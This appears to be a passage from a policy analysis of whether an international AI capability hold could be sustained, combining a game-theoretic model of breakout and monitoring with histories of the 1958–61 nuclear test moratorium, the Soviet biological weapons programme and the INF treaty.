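| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Monitoring could still deter a breakout in month 24, but it would lower each country's payoff by 1.8, leaving it with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

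Deterrence in this model falls far short of security. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The countries are deterred because they value the hold enough that a one-in-three chance of being caught outweighs the temptation to break it. Even the most monitoring they would pay for at the start would miss 51% of breakouts. Cutting the share missed to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the hold is worth to it. A government that suspected its rival of valuing victory more than Gan assumes would have good reason to find this deterrence inadequate.

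### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time. The table shows the last month in which the countries could still sustain the hold.

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cannot begin |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
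| The leader would gain 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The time to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

The hold in the example is due to last 36 months. With half-price monitoring, a secret project started after month 31.8 could not overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule.

Rivals with similar amounts of compute have much less time. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and only its own research to rely on, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for the hold to begin at the normal price of monitoring. At half that price the minimum window is 3.45 months, so the hold could begin, but under Gan's formula it would fail after about five months.

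The United States still has much more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With that split, Gan's formula would give China a catch-up time of about ten months if it were six months behind and could learn nothing from American companies. But a long hold may narrow the compute gap. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that Plan A, which includes a five-year pause, would give the United States 35% and China 20% in 2040. With those shares, the same calculation gives 5.7 months, which is too short for the hold in Gan's main example.

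### How well the model fits a real hold

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose. He calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The payoffs also assume less danger than the scenario he uses for the rest of the model, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to race would not be credible. Safety research during the hold would make the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the hold could then last only until month 10.4, so in this version it is weak at the beginning as well as later on.

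A successful breakout also achieves less than the payoffs suggest. Suppose the follower resumes on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader during the freeze, but after restarting, the leader is still the first to reach the final milestone (AI that surpasses top human experts in every domain), in month 39.6. The follower loses because its research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when both are at the same level. Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before the leader caught up, but that assumption is doubtful between nuclear powers.

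Gan's model covers AI progress up to the top-expert level, which is roughly where Plan A would pause it. The model's dates therefore don't apply directly to a hold that starts there.

The model may also give a secret project too much compute, because the follower's hidden research grows with the country's total computing capacity. If inspectors can stop declared chips from being diverted, a secret project has only the chips it has hidden. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Compute growth would then mostly help a party that withdrew openly or took over its declared data centres before anyone could stop it.

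### Would freezing chip production help?

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because research capacity grows. If compute stopped growing and nothing else made research faster, the window would stay at its initial length throughout the hold.

Slower compute growth alone would help, and compute is already growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. For two countries with equal capability and compute, where a 12-month lead would be decisive, Gan's formula puts the last safe date at month 12.4 if compute doubles every six months, about month 17 if it doubles every nine months, and month 22 if it doubles every year. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit in Plan A of one doubling a year, enforced by tradable compute permits. Growth could also slow without an agreement. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling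 will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the next data centres and chip factories will take longer to build.

The case for a freeze is strongest if the hold might collapse. Forethought calls the unused compute "dry tinder". Under Plan A, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start one.

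These speeds are probably too high. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that compute is not the only input to research. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not produce the result sooner. Gan's assumption about diminishing returns also gives a lower speed, with research ten times as fast by 2033 instead of 25 times. But progress after a hold would still be fast enough to cause trouble. In his example, the leader needs only 3.6 months after a 36-month hold to make progress that would have taken 18 months without one.

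Faster progress after a hold is not always more dangerous. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a pause early in the rise of AI capability can reduce risk even if developers learn nothing from it, because faster progress afterward means they spend less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress no more than doubles the danger of each month. If sudden jumps in capability are harder to control than this assumes, the extra compute available after the pause adds risk.

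A freeze also has drawbacks. It would limit the revenue companies could earn from customers while they wait. Forethought also thinks that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than adding new algorithms, because developers could run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. A freeze also makes hidden chips more important. A covert project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' original compute would keep that share during a freeze, but would fall to a three-thousandth if their compute grew a hundredfold.

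Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with a freeze, because a freeze is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later, but few owners would agree to destroy data centres they had already built.

### Would algorithms keep improving?

Algorithms can keep improving while the number of chips is frozen. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If that continued during a freeze, it would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips every 6.6 months, which is nearly the growth rate Gan assumes for compute itself.

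However, a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow this progress. In the same paper's model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also concludes that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially, because many improvements help mainly in very large training runs.

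It is harder to say how much a freeze would slow algorithmic progress when AI does the research. The paper on time horizons calls its own assumption contestable and leaves out the possibility that software improvements alone could speed up further software improvements.

An agreement could also limit algorithmic research, but inspectors would find those limits harder to check. Plan A instead allows the research, requires companies to publish it, and bans the techniques judged too dangerous to use. This creates a growing store of banned techniques that a party could use immediately after breaking out.

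Publication also helps the follower catch up, while in Gan's model protecting the leader's secrets slows the follower down. Halving the rate at which the follower learns extends its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, whereas halving the growth of its research capacity extends it only to 13.3. An agreement that relies on open research to build confidence therefore loses some of the time that secrecy would provide.

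### Can safety and trust keep pace?

The later months of a hold can be worth a great deal. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% after a 12-month hold, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. (These figures assume that the first country to reach top-expert AI ends the danger for everyone. If the follower's project continues to be dangerous, a 24-month hold leaves the chance at 79%.)

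The parties can make the hold last longer by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and checking that both do it. Gan estimates that this would cut the remaining risk after a 36-month hold by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of mutual holding from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then need a response window of only 5.44 months, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

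This benefit depends on the assumption in Gan's game that the extra safety work makes only the mutual hold safer. But a party that broke out would probably keep much of what it had learned. Suppose safety research halved the risk in every outcome. Holding would then be worth 2.65, an unanswered breakout 3.7, and a race 1.6. By Gan's formula, the countries would need a response window of 17.8 months, far more than they have even on the first day. Successful safety research could therefore remove the fear that kept the parties in the agreement, although a race would then also be less dangerous.

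Better monitoring is a more dependable remedy. To keep the hold going in month 24, the countries would need the price of monitoring to fall by about 17% over the two years. That is a modest fall if inspectors learn from experience, but the required fall grows as the window shrinks further.

Trust could help in other ways. Gan's game covers one review of the agreement at a time, and he thinks repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could slow down step by step if they all trusted the same risk assessments, but that a single defector could restart the race. But a good record of compliance does not lengthen the response window, and if it led the parties to relax their inspections, they would do so when a secret project could overtake them fastest.

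The parties could also plan for the breakout time getting shorter. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes designing a pause to maintain a minimum breakout time, as the old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. Limits on compute or research would have to tighten if the time fell too low. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a pause of fixed length, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development.

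In Gan's example, a fixed period has an advantage if it is short enough. A hold of about 25 months could run its full length, because any breakout after month 18.9 would come too late to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. A 36-month hold would become unstable about halfway through. But a known end date also gives each side a reason to prepare for the restart, and in a repeated game it can weaken cooperation long before that date.

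## What ended the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 to September 1961. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and weapons designers kept working throughout. The pause resembles a capability hold because without tests a country can keep the weapons it has but finds it much harder to build better ones. It ended when the Soviet Union openly withdrew.

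### Why three rivals stopped without a treaty

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers expected, and the fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about fallout grew as testing continued. The three countries conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents.

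President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to stop nuclear testing. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that the United States would lose its allies if it kept testing. Eisenhower told Strauss that the AEC's position offered nothing except an endless arms race.

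The case for a mutual halt to testing grew stronger in 1958, because both the United States and the Soviet Union could expect to gain from one. In March, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would preserve an American lead. Days later, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. State Department analysts thought Moscow saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb while giving up little itself.

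That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Treaty talks would begin on 31 October.

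All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with American participants, reports that the Soviet Union kept testing after the talks had opened. The first Soviet draft treaty would have banned tests from the day of signature and left most details of inspection until later. The Western governments wanted to settle inspection first. The moratorium started without inspectors because the parties expected to agree on them while it lasted.

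### Eisenhower's promise runs out

The talks soon ran into trouble, partly because US Air Force analysts overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. After studying data from American underground tests in 1958, they concluded that many more Soviet earthquakes would look like small nuclear explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. Burr and Montford report that the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

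Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a huge underground cavern, which would muffle it. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that this might make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. For a reasonable chance of catching small tests, inspectors would need to visit about 1,715 suspicious sites a year. Yet a scientific panel had just estimated that muffling even a 10-kiloton test would take a cavern of about a million cubic metres.

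By December 1959 the Defense Department was pressing to resume testing. Vice President Nixon thought Eisenhower would find it hard to announce a resumption just before a planned summit and a visit to the Soviet Union. As a compromise, Eisenhower declared that the American commitment to the moratorium would end on 31 December, leaving the United States "free" to resume testing. He said it would voluntarily refrain from testing while it tried to negotiate a treaty.

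From January 1960, the United States could resume testing without breaking any promise. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to be ready, but the documents do not show that Eisenhower's statement caused the later Soviet preparations.

An agreement seemed close that spring. The negotiators accepted the idea of banning all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend while scientists studied how to detect them. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the Paris summit at which leaders were to settle the remaining questions collapsed. The main dispute afterwards was over how many suspicious events foreign inspectors could investigate in the Soviet Union each year:

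| | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| June 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. He had some grounds, since Eisenhower and other American officials valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

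### French tests outside the moratorium

France belonged to NATO but had never joined the moratorium. It began testing in 1960 and set off its fourth nuclear explosion on 25 April 1961. In March 1961 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the Western allies of a "division of labour" in which the United States and Britain prolonged the talks while France tested on their behalf.

Jacobson and Stein call this claim blatantly false. The French devices were too simple to teach the United States or Britain anything, and Soviet monitoring must have shown this. But they think Moscow may have been genuinely worried about a French bomb, because it would strengthen NATO, might increase China's desire for its own, and proved that a test ban between three countries could not stop others from building nuclear weapons.

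The French tests also gave the Soviet Union an argument that its own promise was void. Tsarapkin had in effect made Soviet restraint conditional on the behaviour of the whole Western alliance. The United States had not accepted that condition and could not have met it, because France was determined to have its own bomb.

### Pressure in Washington

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 and offered several concessions in Geneva, while much of his government wanted to resume testing. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, urged him to resume if 60 days of talks produced no agreement. They wanted atmospheric tests, while the Defense Department would have settled for underground ones. Jacobson and Stein also describe pressure from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the press and the public. In a Gallup poll that July, Americans favoured resuming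 tests by more than two to one.

The weapons laboratories also pressed for tests. Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, campaigned against a ban for years. In August 1961 Livermore's new director, John Foster, called for at least some underground testing. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that tests would make the American stockpile cheaper and more effective.

Suspicion of the Soviet Union added to the pressure to resume testing. Some in the military claimed that the Soviets were already testing in secret, and the head of the CIA said that detecting a small test would be a matter of luck. Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to investigate. In August, the panel reported that secret Soviet tests were feasible, that no evidence showed whether they had happened, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing. The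 Joint Chiefs disputed both the panel's premises and its conclusions.

Kennedy rejected the calls for immediate tests, mainly because he feared the reaction abroad. Leaders of 25 non-aligned countries were about to meet in Belgrade, and the United States wanted the UN General Assembly to back its draft treaty. But Kennedy told the National Security Council in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". A memorandum from late July had already set 1962 as the earliest date for resuming tests. If the Soviet Union had waited, the United States might well have ended the moratorium itself.

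But Kennedy ordered no large-scale preparations. He reasoned that in an open country they would leak, and everyone would take them as proof that he had decided to test. The United States would then suffer the political damage of testing without getting any tests. His government did do some contingency work. *August 1961*, a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a request to the AEC for a standby test plan. Workers in Nevada were also readying tunnels for research on detecting explosions and on their peaceful uses.

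### Pressure in Moscow

When Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna in early June, he said the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. In July he called a meeting at the Kremlin and announced that Soviet testing would resume. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, openly objected. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security.

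Sakharov had earlier proposed ways to manage without tests, including redesigning devices so that the military could deploy them untested, spending more on computers, and dropping the rule that every new weapon needed a full test (Sakharov's memoirs, quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023).

The Soviet military was also pressing Khrushchev to resume, according to Burr and Montford. On 26 July Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that scientists and military leaders were urging him to test a 100-megaton bomb. This may have been true, but Khrushchev also had an obvious interest in frightening McCloy.

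McCloy reported the conversation to Kennedy. The American negotiator in Geneva, Arthur Dean, had also become convinced that the Soviet Union was preparing to test. To show that the United States was not preparing to test, he and McCloy offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine American test sites if the Soviet Union opened its own. Soviet officials called the idea impractical. The United States increased its surveillance of the Soviet Union but did little else.

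### The Soviet Union resumes

On the night of 30–31 August 1961, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would test again. The first explosion followed on 1 September, and American acoustic sensors identified it almost at once.

The moratorium ended during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the occupation rights of the United States, Britain and France in West Berlin. Kennedy had responded with a military build-up, and in August East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall.

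On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests without international inspectors. The Soviet Union would have kept whatever it had gained from its first explosions. Jacobson and Stein report that the officials who drafted the offer meant it seriously but mainly wanted to embarrass Moscow. On 5 September, after the third Soviet test and before Khrushchev had replied, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. He later asked, "What choice did we have?" Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September.

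The first American test, on 15 September, had a yield of 2.6 kilotons. Kennedy had wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet test, but the AEC could not arrange a large test in time.

The Soviet Union suffered little from world opinion. The leaders in Belgrade criticised the United States almost as much. On 27 October the UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to test a bomb of 50 megatons or more, with only the Soviet bloc and Cuba voting against. Three days later the Soviet Union exploded one that Western experts put at 58 megatons. In early September Khrushchev had told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, according to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Iklé had asked that January what would follow the detection of a violation, and disapproval alone was clearly not enough to stop the Soviet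 tests.

### How being ready gave the Soviet Union an advantage

Counts of the Soviet series differ. The JFK Library gives 31 tests in three months. But Herbert Scoville of the CIA told a meeting of American officials on 22 November that they could publicly describe the number as "almost fifty". Early the next year, Time also reported some 50 tests. Scoville had just briefed the meeting on the analysis of the series, so his figure is probably closer.

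A series on this scale needed long preparation. At the same meeting, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since spring 1961. He thought the main build-up in the far north had probably begun in July, and that design work had continued vigorously since 1958. Jacobson and Stein cite experts who thought the preparations must have taken at least six months and more likely a year or longer.

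On either estimate, the Soviet Union was preparing to test while it still took part in the Geneva talks. But Khrushchev could have left the decision to break the moratorium until July, or even until shortly before the first explosion.

During the moratorium, the American laboratories worked on theory instead of testing. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg wrote to Kennedy that they had learned about as much as they could from their 1958 test results and had extended their understanding through calculation. They had introduced new weapons that differed from tested designs as far as was prudent. Except in a few limited areas, he wrote, they could make no further substantial progress without experiments. He also told Kennedy that the moratorium had harmed the country's readiness to test.

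Underground testing was slow. Crews had to dig holes a metre wide and up to 600 metres deep, and after one explosion they dug for almost two months to get a good radioactive sample. Seaborg doubted that tests much above 20 kilotons were feasible in such holes. The United States needed a site in the Pacific, ships and aircraft for larger tests. In late November, a committee Seaborg chaired reviewed 49 possible atmospheric tests, recommended at least 27 and aimed to begin on 1 April.

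The United States resumed atmospheric testing on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. Part of the delay was political. Kennedy did not announce preparations until November, and in early April he and Macmillan were still seeking a treaty. But even if Kennedy had ordered atmospheric tests in September, the laboratories could not have matched the Soviet series that autumn.

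Both countries had observed the moratorium, but it reduced their readiness to test by different amounts. That raised the breakout payoff (T) for the Soviet Union, because it could complete an entire test series before the United States could respond comparably. Kennedy's reluctance to prepare widened the gap in readiness. Preparing to test could do nearly as much political damage as testing in an open country, but did almost none in a closed one.

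### How much did the Soviet Union gain?

The tests improved Soviet weapons. Seaborg thought the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in some aspects of hydrogen bomb technology and perhaps passed it. Time reported that a panel under Bethe had found large gains in explosive power for a given weight, which meant Soviet missiles could carry much more powerful warheads.

The gains did not overturn the military balance. American and British experts agreed in December 1961 that the United States still had the overall nuclear advantage, but warned that the Soviet Union might take the lead in two or three years if the United States did no atmospheric testing. In April 1962, a group of American analysts concluded that a Soviet technical breakthrough was unlikely. By about July, McNamara was telling Kennedy that a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States because it was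 still ahead in several kinds of weapon.

Seaborg worried most that the Soviet Union could do it again, since a treaty would not stop it from spending several more years preparing another series of tests. At the November meeting, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether the treaty could forbid preparations, and nobody could see how. Another official suggested that the United States prepare as well. Seaborg thought this was not feasible, and Bundy agreed that it would be difficult to prepare for something the country had promised not to do.

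### Why did Khrushchev resume testing?

Military need is the best-supported explanation for the preparations. The Soviet Union had tested much less than its rivals. A Soviet diplomat in New York counted 70 Soviet tests and more than a hundred American ones, though the true American figure was closer to 200. The American ambassador in Moscow thought Soviet designers wanted more advanced warheads that used less nuclear material. Other officials pointed to anti-missile weapons, and the Soviet Union also tested several intercontinental missiles that September. Sakharov's objection counts against this explanation, but the improvements American analysts found suggest he underestimated the technical benefits.

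Khrushchev stressed Berlin in explaining why the Soviet Union resumed testing. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he told Nehru on 6 September that the Soviet Union had proposed a German peace treaty, that the West had answered with threats of war, and that he had no choice but to test. He also argued that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as the United States, Britain and France. The White House (1961) called Berlin a pretext, since the Soviet Union had created the crisis.

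The timing partly supports the White House. By the spring, before the Vienna meeting and Kennedy's military build-up, the Soviet Union was already preparing to test, so that summer's events cannot explain why the preparations began. The dispute over Berlin was older, though, and may have been one reason for wanting better weapons. Khrushchev announced his decision to resume testing in July, as the crisis was growing, and Berlin probably affected the timing and how openly he advertised the largest bombs. American officials suspected that he wanted to intimidate the West.

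The French tests are a weaker explanation because they did not create a military threat that required about 50 Soviet explosions. They may still have convinced Khrushchev that a test ban would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which would have made the moratorium less valuable to him.

Pressure from the Soviet military and weapons designers is the hardest factor to assess. Khrushchev's remark to McCloy and the Kremlin meeting suggest that most of those around him either wanted tests or kept quiet. But if he already wanted to resume testing, their advice would also have been convenient. His conversation with Nehru doesn't settle the question, because he was defending his decision to a critic and had good reason to present it as forced on him.

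Together, the documents suggest that the Soviet Union prepared to test because it was behind, and that Khrushchev used those preparations when the Berlin crisis made a show of strength attractive. They do not show that he feared the United States would soon resume testing, although Washington was moving towards doing so.

### The 1963 treaty

The two sides carried out more than 200 tests between them in 1961 and 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought them close to nuclear war and made both more interested in an agreement. They still could not agree on the number of inspections. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to accept five a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

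The Limited Test Ban Treaty solved the detection problem by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in 12 days, and ministers signed it on 5 August, less than two years after the moratorium collapsed. Senator Albert Gore had proposed an atmospheric ban to Eisenhower in November 1958, but the administration had already considered and rejected a partial ban.

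The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had kept the moratorium. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Underground tests continued, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made them routine and so helped the superpowers keep developing weapons.

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate, and they demanded continued underground testing and better monitoring. The government also promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Under Safeguard C, the AEC and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff available, with facilities in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. Congress ended the programme in 1993. It had cost $1.6–3 billion, or roughly $50–100 million a year.

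Kennedy did not prepare to test in 1961 because other countries might have taken preparations for a decision to test. Under Safeguard C, the government announced its readiness as part of the treaty policy, which gave them less reason to draw that conclusion. This readiness also reduced what the Soviet Union could gain from a surprise test series. The treaty limited that gain too, because it let both sides keep their designers and test crews busy with underground tests.

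### How far the comparison with AI goes

A secret AI breakout would be much harder to notice than the Soviet one. Khrushchev announced his tests, and they were so large that sensors would have detected them anyway. Secret AI work is more like the Soviet preparation for those tests, which American officials could date only afterwards. Before August they had warnings from Dean and McCloy but no proof, and Kennedy did not think the warnings justified the political damage from preparing American tests.

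The stakes could also be higher with AI. The Soviet Union gained a few months of testing when each side could already devastate the other. Better bombs did not help its scientists design the next ones faster, whereas better AI might speed up AI research. The United States could therefore take almost eight months to respond in kind without losing its overall lead. In Gan's model, a hold would not begin if the leader needed that long to restart, because its response window would be too short.

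AI companies would probably restart much faster than that. Their chips and engineers would stay in use during a hold, so they would not need the equivalent of a Pacific test site. A surprise restart like the Soviet one would therefore bring less advantage, provided all parties kept similar capacity. But a party could still prepare by collecting untried algorithms and planning experiments, much as Soviet designers worked on weapons they could not yet test. Negotiators of an AI treaty would then face Bundy's question about how to forbid preparation.

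The 1963 treaty is encouraging because it shows that a broken hold need not end cooperation. But the parties could try again only because the breach had not given either of them a decisive advantage. They also agreed to less than they had first wanted, since the treaty still allowed underground tests, and nuclear weapons kept advancing through them. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on only the largest training runs, under which capability could also keep advancing.

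## How did other arms restraints between rivals end?

The 1963 treaty allowed both superpowers to test underground, and they did so for more than two decades. In 1985 the Soviet Union again stopped all testing, this time alone.

### A moratorium that only one side kept

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January 1986, or for longer if the United States also stopped. He extended the halt several times, according to Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The halt lasted about 19 months, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

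President Reagan's officials had several reasons for refusing to join Gorbachev's testing halt. The halt came without inspections, and they remembered how abruptly Khrushchev had resumed testing in 1961. The United States was also building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests, so a joint halt would prevent America from catching up. Moscow also thought it was at risk of falling behind. In a December 1986 statement, it accused Washington of seeking superiority by testing new types of weapon, including lasers for missile defence (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

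The Soviet government gave up its halt on testing slowly. In April 1986, a day after an American test, it said it was no longer bound by the halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*, but it did not test, and Gorbachev renewed the halt in May. That August FBIS (1986), the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted his unusual efforts to justify the halt to the Soviet public and suggested that he might face pressure to resume testing. In a memorandum of 8 December, Zaykov, Chebrikov and colleagues (1986) proposed ending the halt after the first American test of 1987. The foreign minister and the heads of the KGB and the defence ministry all signed the memorandum, so the proposal did not come from the military alone.

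The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing three weeks later, according to *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987). Unlike in 1961, Moscow had announced in advance the condition under which it would resume. The United States had never paused its own tests, so the Soviet resumption was not a breakout.

The halt did some good. The two governments began expert talks on testing in 1986, jointly measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, and ratified two older treaties on underground explosions in 1990. But the United States kept testing even though it could see that Soviet testing had stopped, because it wanted the results of its own tests. The episode is therefore evidence against expecting a rival to slow down once it sees that the other side has stopped.

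### A treaty broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the original British draft.

The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. President Nixon's science advisers considered germ weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Soviet generals saw more to gain from germ weapons. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that they believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and hoped to help close the gap with genetically engineered germs that no enemy knew about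 or could defend against. They also expected to keep the programme secret. Giving up these weapons, as the treaty required, was therefore a bigger sacrifice for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program at about the time its diplomats were agreeing to the ban. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Yet by 1990 the stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains, and the delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska.

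#### Did Soviet officials think America was cheating too?

Every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners may have believed them. When a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site in 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Visiting a closed laboratory could not disprove the Soviet claim that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

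The FBI and the US Army made the suspicion worse after November 1969 by using a double agent to send false messages that a secret American programme continued. They stopped by mid-1971, before the treaty was signed. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Soviet leadership documents available to him do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. According to the Bangor Daily News (2012), his book with Zilinskas does find a smaller effect, in that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

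The most senior Soviet officials probably knew that the United States had no such programme. The New York Review of Books quotes Ken Alibek, a former manager of the Soviet programme, who came to believe that they "must have known all along", because Soviet intelligence had found no real evidence of an American one. Zilinskas agrees that the heads of the intelligence services would have known, but thinks they may not have told the civilians and officers who made decisions. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals obtain money for weapons they favoured.

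The Soviet papers from 1969 to 1971 remain secret, so nobody can settle the question. The available evidence suggests that false suspicion helped the programme's supporters overcome doubters, but the hope of a secret advantage mattered more. Better proof of American honesty might therefore have weakened the case for cheating without removing it.

The breach remained hidden until a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, mostly in private, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied it. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996. The United States did not restart its own programme, and the treaty is still in force. Britain and the United States could do without biological weapons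 because they had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

### A treaty that did not bind China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty*. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. An American president could make that decision without asking Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

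President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation of the treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile and China's freedom to build missiles that the treaty denied to the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaches.

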